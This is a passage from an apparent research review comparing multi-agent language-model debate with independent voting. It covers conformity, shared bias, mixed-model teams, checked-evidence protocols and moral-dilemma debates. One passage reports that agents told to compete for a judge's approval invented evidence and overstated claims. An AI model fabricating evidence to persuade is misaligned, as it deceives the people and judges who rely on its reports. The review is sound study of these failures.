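Agents also did better with unrelated rationales than with relevant ones in five of the six rows. Unrelated rationales can still help, because worked solutions to other problems can demonstrate useful arithmetic or layout. Even so, discussion looks less useful if agents do no worse with their peers' reasoning about a different question. This fits the result of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's similar control.

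The direction of these gaps is more certain than their size. Only Qwen's GSM-Hard result comes from a large set, of 1,017 problems. The others come from 100 questions, each answered three times, so Qwen's six-point deficit on MMLU-Hard amounts to about six questions. Llama's differences could easily be due to chance.

Agreement followed a different pattern from accuracy. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured agreement as the average share of the ten agents that gave the most common answer. They also measured how often a right agent is wrong in the next round (the subversion rate, which they call the *vulnerability rate*) and how often a wrong agent becomes right (the correction rate, which they call the *recovery rate*). The last two columns below are for debate.

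| % | Agreement, debate | Agreement, self-correction | Vulnerability | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 83.5 | 73.0 | 6.9 | 18.8 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 42.3 | 55.2 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 67.6 | 46.5 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 90.1 | 81.7 | 12.9 | 18.9 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 83.5 | 84.1 | 14.8 | 17.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 79.6 | 64.0 | 21.4 | 15.8 |

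With Qwen and Llama, debate raised agreement 8 to 21 points more than self-correction did, but didn't improve accuracy. Rationales unrelated to the question didn't raise agreement in this way, so the extra agreement came from what the peers wrote about the question.

On MMLU-Hard, a Qwen agent with a wrong answer is more likely to switch to the right one (the recovery rate) than an agent with the right answer is to switch to a wrong one (the vulnerability rate). But when about 60% of the agents are right, more agents can lose a right answer than can gain one, so the gains and losses nearly cancel out. In each round, a group of 100 such agents would lose 7.7 right answers and gain 7.6.

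Ministral's 70% vulnerability rate on GSM-Hard probably doesn't measure persuasion, because many answers may have been cut off. Agents had only 350 tokens for each answer. When Bertalanič and Fortuna tried the same limit on MMLU-Hard, Ministral ran out of tokens so often that 82% of its answers were unreadable. They raised the limit for MMLU-Hard but not for GSM-Hard. Agreement also fell in the GSM-Hard debates, as we would expect if many answers were incomplete.

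Debate also made some right answers disappear from the group altogether, so no voting rule could choose them. On GSM-Hard, the share of problems for which at least one of the ten Qwen agents had the right answer rose from 40% to 70% by the third round with self-correction, but only to 65% with debate.

These were all small models, but Hao and colleagues saw something similar with GPT-4o. Across 4,900 questions, a vote among five agents was right 77.35% of the time, whether they had reconsidered alone or read each other's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading each other's reasoning corrected the group's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

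Discussion doesn't always produce agreement, though it did more often than not in the studies above. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), one round of standard debate raised the share of questions with no majority answer from 0.4% to 15.2% on one dataset and from 5.6% to 14.2% on another.

### A shared leaning that discussion amplifies

Identical agents often favour the same answer before the debate starts. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) models how the debate then unfolds with an equation that physicists use to describe how tiny magnets line up with one another.

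Suppose a question has two options. Count an answer as +1 if an agent picks one option and −1 if it picks the other, and let $m(t)$ be the average over all the agents in round $t$. An even split gives $m = 0$, and consensus gives +1 or −1. Two forces act on each agent. Its own leaning has strength $h$, which is positive if it favours the +1 option. Its peers pull it towards their average answer with strength $J$. Randomness weakens both, and $\beta$ is large when there is little of it. In the model, $\beta = 1/T$, where $T$ is the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's choices are. For a large group of identical agents,

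$$m(t+1) = \tanh\left[\beta\left(J\,m(t) + h\right)\right].$$

The next round's average depends on the pull of this round's average plus the agents' own leaning, both scaled by $\beta$. The function $\tanh$ hardly changes small numbers but levels off for large ones, so the result stays between −1 and +1.

The threshold is at $\beta J = 1$ because of how the group behaves near an even split. When agents have no leaning ($h = 0$) and the group's imbalance $m$ is small, $\tanh(\beta J m)$ is close to $\beta J m$, so each round multiplies the imbalance by about $\beta J$. A chance imbalance therefore shrinks towards zero if $\beta J$ is below 1, and grows until nearly everyone agrees if $\beta J$ is above 1.

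A small leaning then decides which way the group tips. Suppose $\beta h = 0.1$, so that each agent working alone picks the favoured option 55% of the time. The equation gives these shares of agents choosing that option:

| Strength of peer influence | Independent answers | After 1 exchange | After 2 | After 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta J = 0.5$ | 55.0% | 57.4% | 58.6% | 59.2% | 59.7% |
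| $\beta J = 2$ | 55.0% | 64.5% | 79.6% | 92.9% | 98.3% |

If the favoured option is wrong, a large group that votes without talking will also choose it almost every time, but the vote will be close, at about 55 to 45. In this example, three exchanges with strong influence leave the winner unchanged but make the group nearly unanimous, which hides how weak the case for that option was.

Debates usually have three to ten agents, and in groups this small, chance turns the sharp threshold into a gradual change. In Okawa's version for debates, peer influence also grows with the number of peers each agent reads. Wrong consensus should therefore be less likely if agents read fewer peers, conform less, or answer at a higher temperature.

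Okawa tested this on two practical tasks, with seven rounds of debate in each. In one, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano recommended how to invest $10,000. Below a temperature of about 0.5, a moderate initial preference for American shares became strong and shared within one or two exchanges. At higher temperatures, the recommendations stayed more varied. Low-temperature portfolios also earned less relative to a world index fund, but Okawa measured returns over only five weeks, which is too short to show that they were bad investments.

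In the other task, six agents, all copies of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, judged which of two answers was better, one from each model. Human ratings of 148 pairs served as the answer key. At low temperatures, the judges quickly agreed that their own model's answers were better, and groups of GPT-3.5 judges matched the human ratings less often. This is better evidence than the investment test because the shared bias pulled judgments away from an independent standard, while a preference for American shares isn't a mistake in itself.

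Okawa also used tasks with no right answer, such as choosing between the letters O and I, or deciding whether Jane or John should take on a set of duties. In the letter task, Okawa could add a push of known size towards one option. At low temperatures, even a weak push was often enough to make the whole group agree, roughly as the equation predicts.

But low temperature can produce agreement without any influence between agents. Suppose an agent has a leaning of $h = 0.1$ and doesn't read the other agents' answers, so $J = 0$. At $T = 1$ it picks the favoured option 55% of the time. At $T = 0.1$ it does so 88% of the time, because randomness overrides its leaning less often. Ten copies of that agent at $T = 0.1$ would mostly agree without reading each other's answers.

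De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to separate these two causes. De Nobili arranged copies of a small model on a grid, where each copy was shown the yes-or-no states of its four neighbours and chose its own, then estimated how much each choice depended on the neighbours and how much on a built-in preference for one of the words. The built-in preference outweighed the neighbours' influence in all three models tested. The gap was largest in Phi-4-mini, which hardly responded to its neighbours. Llama 3.1 8B responded most, but even at the lowest temperature, four unanimous neighbours had only half as much influence as its own preference.

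Agents in this experiment saw no arguments and answered a question with no real content, which was which state they would "like". The result therefore reveals little about how easily a good or bad argument would move them, but it weakens the case for attributing every agreement to conformity. De Nobili concludes that when shared bias dominates, agreement among several copies is no better evidence than repeated answers from one copy. Stopping the discussion wouldn't help much then, because the agents would make the same mistake separately.

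The two studies used different models and tasks, so both accounts may be right in different settings. Raising the temperature isn't a reliable fix. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised it from 0.4 to 0.7, their agents' first answers varied more, but the agents ended up agreeing about as much as before.

The bias doesn't have to be a simple preference for one option. It can be a shared misreading of the question, as Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, describe. In their model, an agent infers some underlying idea $\theta$ behind a question $x$ and answers accordingly. It treats its peers' responses $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ as further clues, so the probability it gives to each idea is

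$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1, \ldots, z_n) \propto P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta).$$

Each peer's response multiplies the odds again, so the agent treats a repeated answer as new evidence. Suppose the question alone makes the right reading four times as probable as a wrong one, and each peer's response is twice as likely under the wrong reading as under the right one. The first response cuts the odds for the right reading from 4 to 2, the second makes them even, and the third puts the wrong reading ahead by 2 to 1. If the three peers are copies that made the same error for the same reason, the agent has counted one error three times.

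Estornell and Liu prove that as similar responses pile up, an agent's next answer comes to depend only on the idea behind them, not on the question. They say a model has a *misconception* if, for more than half of the questions that come from one idea, it finds a particular wrong idea more plausible than that one. In their theoretical model, expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more agents share a misconception. They doubt that adding more models would help much, because models tend to learn from overlapping data and pick up the same errors.

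Their experiments support part of this explanation. When they controlled which 11 responses an agent read, the agent was more likely to repeat an answer if more of those responses contained it. On three of their four benchmarks, debate improved accuracy less when the first responses were more alike. But debate still usually beat a single agent, and on arithmetic it raised the accuracy of six copies of GPT-3.5 from 53% to 88%. Debate is least reliable on questions where the models share a misconception, and an answer key is the usual way to identify those questions.

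### What wrong agreement looks like from inside

As the treasure-chest and concert debates showed, the transcript of a debate that ends in a wrong answer looks much like one that ends in the right answer, whether the agents gave in, shared a bias or just settled on the same mistake. Letting the debate run longer doesn't expose the error. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, some debates lasted 12 rounds, and few agents were still changing their answers in the late rounds.

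In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), one round of debate removed almost all disagreement, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. The researchers also replaced one ballot with a check on the answer. This corrected errors when used before the debate but had no effect afterwards, because one changed vote can't overturn a unanimous group.

Agreement can be higher where accuracy is lower. On MMLU-Hard, 90% of Qwen's agents backed the most common answer after debate, compared with 82% after self-correction, but debate was right 61% of the time and self-correction 67%. Without the answer key, most people would have trusted the debates more. On a moral question, the best available sign of doubt may be the answers the agents gave before they read each other's.

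## When does discussion beat voting?

Discussion is most likely to beat voting when agents can tell each other something that more samples wouldn't supply. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi names three situations where this could happen: the agents hold different evidence, they are different models whose mistakes are less alike, or something outside the debate can check their answers. The agents' goals and the way the group settles on a final answer may also matter. Most of the debates that researchers have compared with voting met none of these conditions. Copies of one model read the same question and tried to agree, and they did about as well as a vote using the same amount of compute, or slightly worse.

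### Different models

Copies of one model tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so a different model may catch an error that another copy would miss. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a small change to existing debate methods, having the program pick a model at random from a pool for each agent's response. This improved every debate method they tried.

However, this result comes from comparing mixed debates with single-model debates. A vote among different models would also benefit from their different mistakes, so a mixed debate needs to beat a mixed vote to show that discussion helps. Ferreira and colleagues ran that comparison with 80 teams of three models. No team had two models of the same generation from one developer, and the teams covered every combination of strong, middling and weak members. Each team debated for three rounds. The control was a vote among nine independent answers,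 three from each of the team's models.

Voting beat debate by an average of 1.0 percentage point across four tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 1.6. Debate scored higher in only 83 of 320 comparisons, and it trailed by almost the same margin on a second set of problems. The table also includes four smaller groups of teams in which one model filled two of the places. The five-agent teams were compared with a vote among 15 answers.

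| Team (accuracy, %) | Number of teams | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | 80 | 88.4 | 89.4 |
| Two models, the stronger one twice | 15 | 83.0 | 85.7 |
| Two models, the weaker one twice | 15 | 79.8 | 81.4 |
| Four models, the strongest one twice | 20 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| Four models, the weakest one twice | 20 | 90.5 | 90.0 |

Debate did better relative to voting in teams with more distinct models, but those teams also had more agents, so we can't tell which made the difference. Debate clearly beat voting in only one case, by 2.8 points on MMLU, in teams of four different models plus a second copy of the weakest. With five kinds of team and four tasks, one such result could be luck.

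Mixed teams were still good at correcting themselves. When the first-round majority was wrong, mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical agents. Part of that gap may be because the mixed teams' mistakes were easier to correct. If at least two of three identical agents get a question wrong, it is probably hard for that model, whereas in a mixed team two weak models may have outvoted a strong one that knew the answer.

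These corrections didn't make discussion more accurate than a larger vote, because the vote corrects many of the same mistakes. In a separate test with ten mixed teams, one round of discussion raised accuracy from 84.6% for the teams' first answers to 87.2%, and further rounds added nothing.

Mixing models seems to help mainly by pooling their answers, whether or not the models discuss them. In 19 cases on knowledge tasks, a debate among weak or middling models beat its best member's solo score by at least ten points. Debate gained an average of 13.5 points in those cases and voting gained 16.4, even though the cases were selected because debate did well. ReConcile's discussions did beat a vote among the same three models on StrategyQA, but that vote used fewer responses, and the models could draw on human explanations in the discussions.

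Different models also disagree with each other more than copies of the same model do. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) measured this on 50 survey questions about political and social issues. Agents answered alone, then took turns replying to each other and stated how far they agreed with the message they were answering. Some pairs were copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, and others combined models from different developers. With no instruction about tone, the copies strongly agreed with 87% of messages and the mixed pairs with 67%. When the prompt told agents to stress-test each position, mixed pairs leaned towards disagreement in 43.7% of replies and copies in 12.0%, as the copies mostly qualified their agreement instead.

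This disagreement rarely changed an answer. In every kind of group, agents ended with their first choice in over 90% of comparisons. In one mixed debate, both agents began by completely rejecting the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. One challenged the other's reasons, including the idea that university is a fundamental right. The other conceded the point and rewrote its explanation, but kept its answer. Survey questions like these have no right answers, so Qian couldn't measure whether agents were right to keep theirs. Still, even many objections in a transcript are poor evidence that the agents reconsidered their conclusions.

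### Different evidence

Agents can give each other new information about the answer if they have different evidence, but not if they have all read the same question. Psychologists study this in human groups with *hidden-profile tasks*, in which each member knows some facts that everyone has and some that few others have. The shared facts favor a wrong choice, and the group can identify the right one only by combining what its members know. For example, everyone on a hiring panel may have read the same glowing reference for one applicant, while each member also knows a different reason to prefer a second applicant.

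Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave 200 such problems to five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which chose among four candidates. All five agents saw the same four criteria, which favoured a decoy, and each also saw two of six further criteria, which favoured the right candidate. In a control version of the debate, the program replaced each peer's message with one from a different problem.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per problem |
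|---|---|---|
| Vote among 5 agents | 7.7 | 3,965 |
| Vote among 30 samples | 1.0 | 23,002 |
| Debate | 18.2 | 23,604 |
| Debate with messages from other problems | 24.8 | 34,819 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | none |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5 | 777 |

Voting fails here because most voters' evidence favours the decoy, and adding voters makes the result worse, as the jury theorem predicts. Debate scored 17 points higher than a vote that used nearly the same number of tokens. This lead is much larger than usual, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi added the comparison after the main tests. In the planned comparison, with votes among at most five agents, debate led by 7.3 points, but a stricter estimate reduced the lead to 3.5, which could be chance.

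In the other rows, debate scored below guessing and below a control in which agents read messages about a different problem. About 79% of first answers named the decoy. When an agent and its four peers all named it, the agent switched away only 4% of the time in the real debates, but 63% of the time after reading irrelevant messages. Relevant messages seem to have kept agents on a shared mistake, while irrelevant ones seem to have made them switch often enough to raise their accuracy to about the level of guessing. The control isn't a perfect match, since it used 48% more tokens and the same four candidate names appeared in every problem.

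The agents also failed to share what they knew. They all mentioned every one of their private criteria in only 6% of problems. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, did even worse in a smaller test. It solved all 50 problems when it had the full evidence and none when the evidence was split among agents. About 94% of its text was private reasoning that its peers couldn't read.

Agents with different evidence therefore have something useful to tell each other, but they may not share it or use what they hear. Stronger models may be better at both. In many cases, giving all the evidence to one agent would avoid the problem and take less compute. Discussion is more useful when that isn't possible, for example because the documents are too long for one prompt or some are confidential.

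Unequal evidence has helped more clearly in debates before a judge. Qian cites a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which debate beat direct questioning when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. But there the judge learns from the debaters, who don't need to learn from each other.

### Rewarding agreement or evidence

In standard debate, agents may also withdraw a useful objection in order to agree. Chen and colleagues examined this problem using error detection in their study of why debate fails (not the study that introduced ReConcile). Two models had to decide whether a response by GPT-4 contained a mistake, such as a maths problem that didn't meet its requirements. A second model should help with this task, because it only has to notice something the first one missed.

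They first calculated what perfect pooling would achieve by counting a pair as right whenever either model was right. Depending on the pair and the task, this removed 18% to 77% of the better model's errors. These figures overstate what discussion could do, because the questions have yes-or-no answers. If two agents answer by flipping coins, each is right half the time, but at least one is right 75% of the time, so perfect pooling would remove half their errors even though neither knows anything.

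The real debates gained much less. The table shows average scores over ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score combines the share of real errors that a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, giving more weight to finding errors. "Evidence-based debate" is Chen and colleagues' own protocol.

| Pair | Better model alone | Other model alone | Consensus-seeking debate | Evidence-based debate |
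|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B (GPT judges) | 81.0 | 77.3 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B (Llama judges) | 81.0 | 77.3 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 62.4 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 62.4 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Chen and colleagues say that consensus-seeking debate performs close to the average of its two agents, because a strong agent gives up correct judgments to agree with a weaker one. Debate did somewhat better than that in every row of their results, scoring above the pair's average, and it beat both models when they were about equally good. But when GPT-4o-mini debated the much weaker Mistral Small, the pair scored four points below GPT-4o-mini alone.

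Their argument about lost disagreement goes like this. Let $R(Z)$ be the chance that an ideal judge gives the wrong verdict after reading $Z$. Write $X_0$ for the information the judge starts with, $M$ for everything the agents could tell it, and $\Phi(M)$ for what remains once the agents have dropped their disagreements. Then

$$R(X_0, \Phi(M)) \ge R(X_0, M).$$

An ideal judge can ignore unhelpful messages, so removing messages never improves its verdicts. Removing them makes its verdicts worse if a removed disagreement would sometimes have changed the verdict.

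Suppose a judge considers a response twice as likely to be sound as faulty. One agent has nothing to add. The other points out that the response breaks a stated requirement, which is eight times as likely if the response is faulty. The judge's odds become 4 to 1 that it is faulty. If the second agent withdraws its objection to reach agreement, the odds stay at 2 to 1 that the response is sound.

A confident but mistaken objection can mislead a real judge, so keeping disagreements helps only if the judge can usually tell good objections from bad ones. When Chen and colleagues had the agents compete to persuade the judge, the agents invented evidence and overstated their claims. In that setup, GPT-4o-mini and Llama scored 62 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, far below either model alone.

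In the evidence-based protocol, each agent is instructed to supply points the other has missed, accept the other's correct points, and look for weaknesses in its own claims. Agents quote the text they rely on, and a program checks that each quotation matches the source exactly. A judge model then gives the verdict. If the two agents agree at the start, the program skips the debate. Chen and colleagues changed the instructions and rules but didn't train the models, so the agents receive no reward for good evidence.

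This protocol used about 14,700 tokens per question and beat self-consistency with 14 samples from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama. It also beat a vote that combined samples from both models, even when the vote used 28 calls. I think this is the best evidence for discussion when compute is equal, because the same two models took part in the debate and the vote. But the debate also had a judge and a quotation check, so we can't tell how much the exchange itself contributed.

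The size of the advantage depended on the task. Prompts meant to draw harmful responses from models succeeded 0.3% of the time when Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B used the protocol, compared with 32% for Qwen alone and 15% for Llama alone, each with eight calls. On maths, the advantage was small or absent. With 16 calls, the same pair scored 90.6% on GSM8K under the protocol, compared with 90.8% for Qwen sampling alone. On a set of competition maths problems, the protocol led by 20% to 13%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

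*Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to preserve disagreement, without a judge. After each round, a filter model chooses which responses to pass on, favouring those that differ from each other and from the majority's answer. If two agents answer A and one answers B, the agents that chose A read only the case for B. For each of four small models, the method beat majority voting by an average of one to six points across six benchmarks.

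The method also told agents how certain each response was and which answer had the most votes. Neither addition did as well alone, which suggests that the filter helped. But the comparison may favour debate. If the vote counted only the agents' first answers, as in Choi and colleagues' experiments, the debates used more compute, and a larger vote might have closed some of the gap.

### Ending a discussion by consensus or by vote

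The best way to end a discussion may depend on the task. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven decision rules in debates among three copies of Llama 3 8B, each playing a different expert. Under the consensus rules, agents refined a shared solution until enough of them accepted it. Under the voting rules, they discussed the question for three rounds while keeping several solutions open, then voted. Every vote followed discussion, so the experiment doesn't compare debate with independent voting.

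| Task (score, %) | One agent, step by step | Consensus rules | Voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 54.0 | 51.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 36.0 | 31.1 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 43.6 | 56.7 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 28.4 | 54.8 |

On average, consensus did better than voting by 2.8 points on the first three tasks, which test knowledge, but did worse by 13.2 points on the other three, which test reasoning. The voting averages leave out one voting rule that often failed to produce a winner. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that seeking consensus makes agents check each other's facts repeatedly, while voting lets them explore several lines of reasoning.

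The advice to use consensus for knowledge and voting for reasoning is less well supported than these averages suggest. Almost all of voting's advantage comes from SQuAD and MuSR, and the two methods scored about the same on StrategyQA. MuSR's murder mysteries normally have two suspects, so a score of 28% would be far below guessing, and the format of the answers may explain part of that gap. On SQuAD, consensus did better on questions whose answers weren't in the text. The rules also changed how long agents talked, with consensus groups taking 1.4 rounds on average to decide and voting groups taking 3.4.

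When Kaesberg and colleagues varied the number of discussion rounds before the vote on StrategyQA, more rounds slightly lowered accuracy. The trend was weak, and accuracy jumped at the tenth round, but it fits Ferreira and colleagues' finding that mixed teams got nearly all their benefit from the first exchange. In Kaesberg and colleagues' experiments, having every agent draft an answer before reading the others' raised scores by up to 3.3%, and a protocol that also limited communication raised them by up to 7.4%, so keeping agents more independent helped even within a discussion.

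### A check from outside

All of these methods rely mainly on models to recognise which answers are right. A check from outside the group can make discussion much more reliable by rejecting changes from right answers to wrong ones. In the earlier example, with a correction rate of 0.3 and a subversion rate of 0.1, accuracy moved towards 75%. If a check accepts every correction but only one in ten of the harmful changes, the subversion rate falls to 0.01 and the limit rises to 0.3/0.31, or about 97%.

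Even a poor check can help. In that example, discussion made a group that started at 85% accuracy less accurate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula implies that the same group would improve if a check let every correction through and blocked about half of the harmful changes.

Formal mathematics has an almost perfect check of this kind. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and a computer checks every logical step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of finite groups. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages, and the Lean version has about 43 million lines.

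In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that the work exposed a problem in a published argument for one of the theorems involved. They completed the proof in a different way. Agents who had only discussed the published argument might have agreed that it was sound, but Lean checks each step regardless of whether it appears in the literature or how many agents endorse it.

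The agents in these projects divided up a task that was far too large for one agent, and the checker let them build on each other's results without having to trust them. This was not debate, in which agents answer the same question separately and then revise their answers after reading each other's.

The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much this depends on organisation. Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, which DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes as a shared tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. They used it to choose what to prove next and worked on different parts in parallel. In 11 days they proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

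We can also check independent attempts and keep any that passes, so a checker doesn't automatically give discussion an advantage. A fair comparison gives both methods the same checker. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test of this idea, agents debated Python programming problems with the evidence split among them and their code checked. They scored 8.7 points higher than agents who read irrelevant messages, but with only 80 problems this could be chance.

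Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend, so people still have to. Few questions outside mathematics and programming have a check as reliable as Lean's, and no moral question does.

### Conditions under which talk helped

Talk improved results in these experiments when:

- agents from different models had similar ability, backed their claims with quotations that a program checked, and left the verdict to a judge
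- each agent held evidence that others lacked, although the agents shared too little of it to do better than guessing
- a filter passed on answers that disagreed with the majority instead of repeating it
- agents first answered alone and then exchanged answers once, which improved on their own first vote but not on a larger one

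## What happens when language models debate moral questions?

Without an answer key, experiments on moral debates can show how often agents agree, which agents change their verdicts and in which direction, but not whether the debates improve their judgment.

### Blame in everyday conflicts

The largest experiment, by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, used 1,000 everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole". They collected 3,272 posts from early 2025, recent enough that the models had probably not seen them in training, and kept those on which commenters disagreed most. The agents could decide that the poster was at fault, that the poster was not, that nobody was, that everybody was, or that they needed more information.

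GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated in pairs. In the simultaneous format, both models gave a verdict before either saw the other's. They were told to change a verdict if necessary, but not just to reach consensus. The last column gives the share of all 1,000 conflicts on which each model changed its first verdict.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed verdict |
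|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

(The printed figures for Claude and Gemini add up to 103%, so at least one of them is wrong.)

Most disagreements ended in consensus, but in GPT's debates this was nearly always because the other model adopted GPT's verdict. GPT changed its verdict in only six debates with Gemini, so at least 284 of the 290 agreements they reached were on GPT's first verdict. With Claude, at least 214 of 245 were.

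This affects the outcome because the models started with different leanings. GPT's first verdict cleared the author in 79% of its debates with Claude and 85% of those with Gemini. Claude and Gemini did so only slightly more than half the time. Gemini blamed the author in about a third of cases, and GPT in about 4%. Adding GPT to a simultaneous debate therefore pushes the final verdicts towards clearing the author, however good or bad its arguments are.

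Gemini's verdicts changed even before it had read another agent's answer. It cleared the author 27% of the time when it judged the conflicts alone, and 51% of the time in the first round of a debate, when its instructions described the debate. Its opening verdict in a debate matched its solo verdict on only about 54% of conflicts, about as often as it matched GPT's opening verdict. GPT matched its own solo verdicts about 86% of the time and Claude about 75%. Random sampling explains some of these mismatches, but it wouldn't nearly double the share of authors that Gemini cleared.

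### The effect of speaking first

In the sequential format, the second agent reads the first agent's verdict before giving its own. Claude and GPT agreed in the first round in nearly 90% of their debates when Claude spoke first, but in only 40% when GPT did, compared with 66% when neither could see the other's verdict. So GPT usually went along with a verdict it had just read, while Claude agreed with GPT less often when it had read GPT's verdict than when it hadn't. The different instructions for the two formats might explain Claude's result, but conformity can't. Gemini behaved like GPT, agreeing in the first round in about 90% of its debates when it spoke second, whichever model it faced.

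GPT hardly ever changed its verdict in simultaneous debates, yet it readily followed Claude in sequential ones. To separate these tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model of each verdict. For model $m$ judging conflict $d$ in round $r$, the score of verdict $v$ is

$$\theta_{mv} + \phi_{dv} + \alpha_m \mathbb{1}(v = v_{m,r-1}) + \gamma^{\text{prev}}_m n^{\text{prev}}_v + \gamma^{\text{within}}_m n^{\text{within}}_v,$$

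and a higher score makes the verdict more probable. The first two terms stand for the model's general liking for the verdict and how well the verdict suits the conflict. The third is inertia, which applies if the model gave the same verdict in the previous round. The last two are conformity, which grows with the number of times the verdict has appeared in previous rounds and earlier in the current round. The table converts the fitted values into odds ratios, the factors by which the odds of a verdict are multiplied.

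| Odds ratio | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia: the model gave this verdict last round | 8.31 | 4.39 | 2.76 |
| Conformity: each appearance in previous rounds | 1.30 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Conformity: each appearance earlier in this round | 9.20 | 1.03 | 5.21 |

Suppose each model would otherwise give some verdict 20% of the time. If another agent has just given that verdict in the same round, the probability rises to 70% for GPT and 57% for Gemini, but stays at about 20% for Claude. If GPT gave the verdict itself in the previous round, the probability is 68%. These figures help explain GPT's behaviour. It tends to keep its first verdict, but if it speaks second, that verdict depends heavily on what it has just read. Other versions of the statistical model gave effects of different sizes but much the same ranking of the three models.

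When all three models debated in sequence, they reached consensus on almost every conflict, but the speaking order affected the verdict. With GPT first and Claude last, they cleared the author in over 70% of cases. This tendency disappeared when Claude spoke second. A developer who chose the order for convenience would therefore influence the verdicts, probably without realising it.

Two further sets of debates show how much these habits vary. DeepSeek-V3.2 had slightly more inertia than GPT and cleared the author in 91% of its first verdicts, but it tended to avoid a verdict that another agent had just given, with an odds ratio of about 0.5. The small Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict in 45% of debates, more than any other model, but this readiness to change didn't guarantee agreement. Between 28% and 31% of its debates ended without consensus, about twice the rate for the larger 70B version,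 and in some of these it kept switching between verdicts.

Instructions also affected the results, though the models still differed. When the prompt gave consensus the same weight as correctness, every model changed its verdict more often, but GPT still changed least. The share of debates that ended without consensus fell from 17.4% to 7.3% for GPT and Gemini, but rose slightly for Claude and Gemini, from 11.5% to 12.9%. When agents were told to concentrate on convincing their opponent, every pair failed to reach consensus more often.

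### Do the reasons converge too?

Agents could agree on a verdict for different reasons. To check, Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy, honest communication, and empathy. They scored the similarity of two explanations as the number of values in both divided by the number of distinct values in either. For example, two explanations with five values each, three of them shared, score 3/7, or 0.43.

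The values cited in the agents' explanations had a similarity of 0.40 to 0.48 when the agents agreed on the verdict, and 0.25 to 0.30 when they disagreed. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the values in each explanation. When a human or a different model labelled the same explanations, their lists had a similarity to Gemini's of only about 0.53 to 0.55, so agents who agreed cited values almost as similar as the labels could show.

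In debates that began with disagreement, similarity rose by 30% to 60% when the agents reached consensus and by 6% to 17% when they didn't. After changing their verdicts, Claude and Gemini often adopted the values of personal liberty that GPT had cited, while GPT most often adopted empathy.

This doesn't show that the values changed the agents' verdicts. A model that switches to clearing the author has to justify the new verdict, and it can take its reasons from the explanation it has just read. In a separate test, when the prompt told agents to emphasise empathy, GPT cited it in about half its messages instead of a quarter, but the number of rounds and the rate of verdict changes stayed much the same.

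### Harming one person to help many

The Reddit conflicts show which agent gives way, but not whether discussion itself shifts moral judgments in a particular direction. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) looked for such a shift in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, using dilemmas from moral psychology. Many of these dilemmas are about whether it is acceptable to harm one person to help several others. Approving of the harm counts as a utilitarian answer, because utilitarians judge acts by their total effect on everyone's well-being.

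The study tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3 32B and QwQ. Each model rated the acceptability of the action in each dilemma from 1 to 7, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies. The groups discussed each dilemma for six rounds and were told to work towards a shared judgment. Each copy then reflected privately and gave a final rating.

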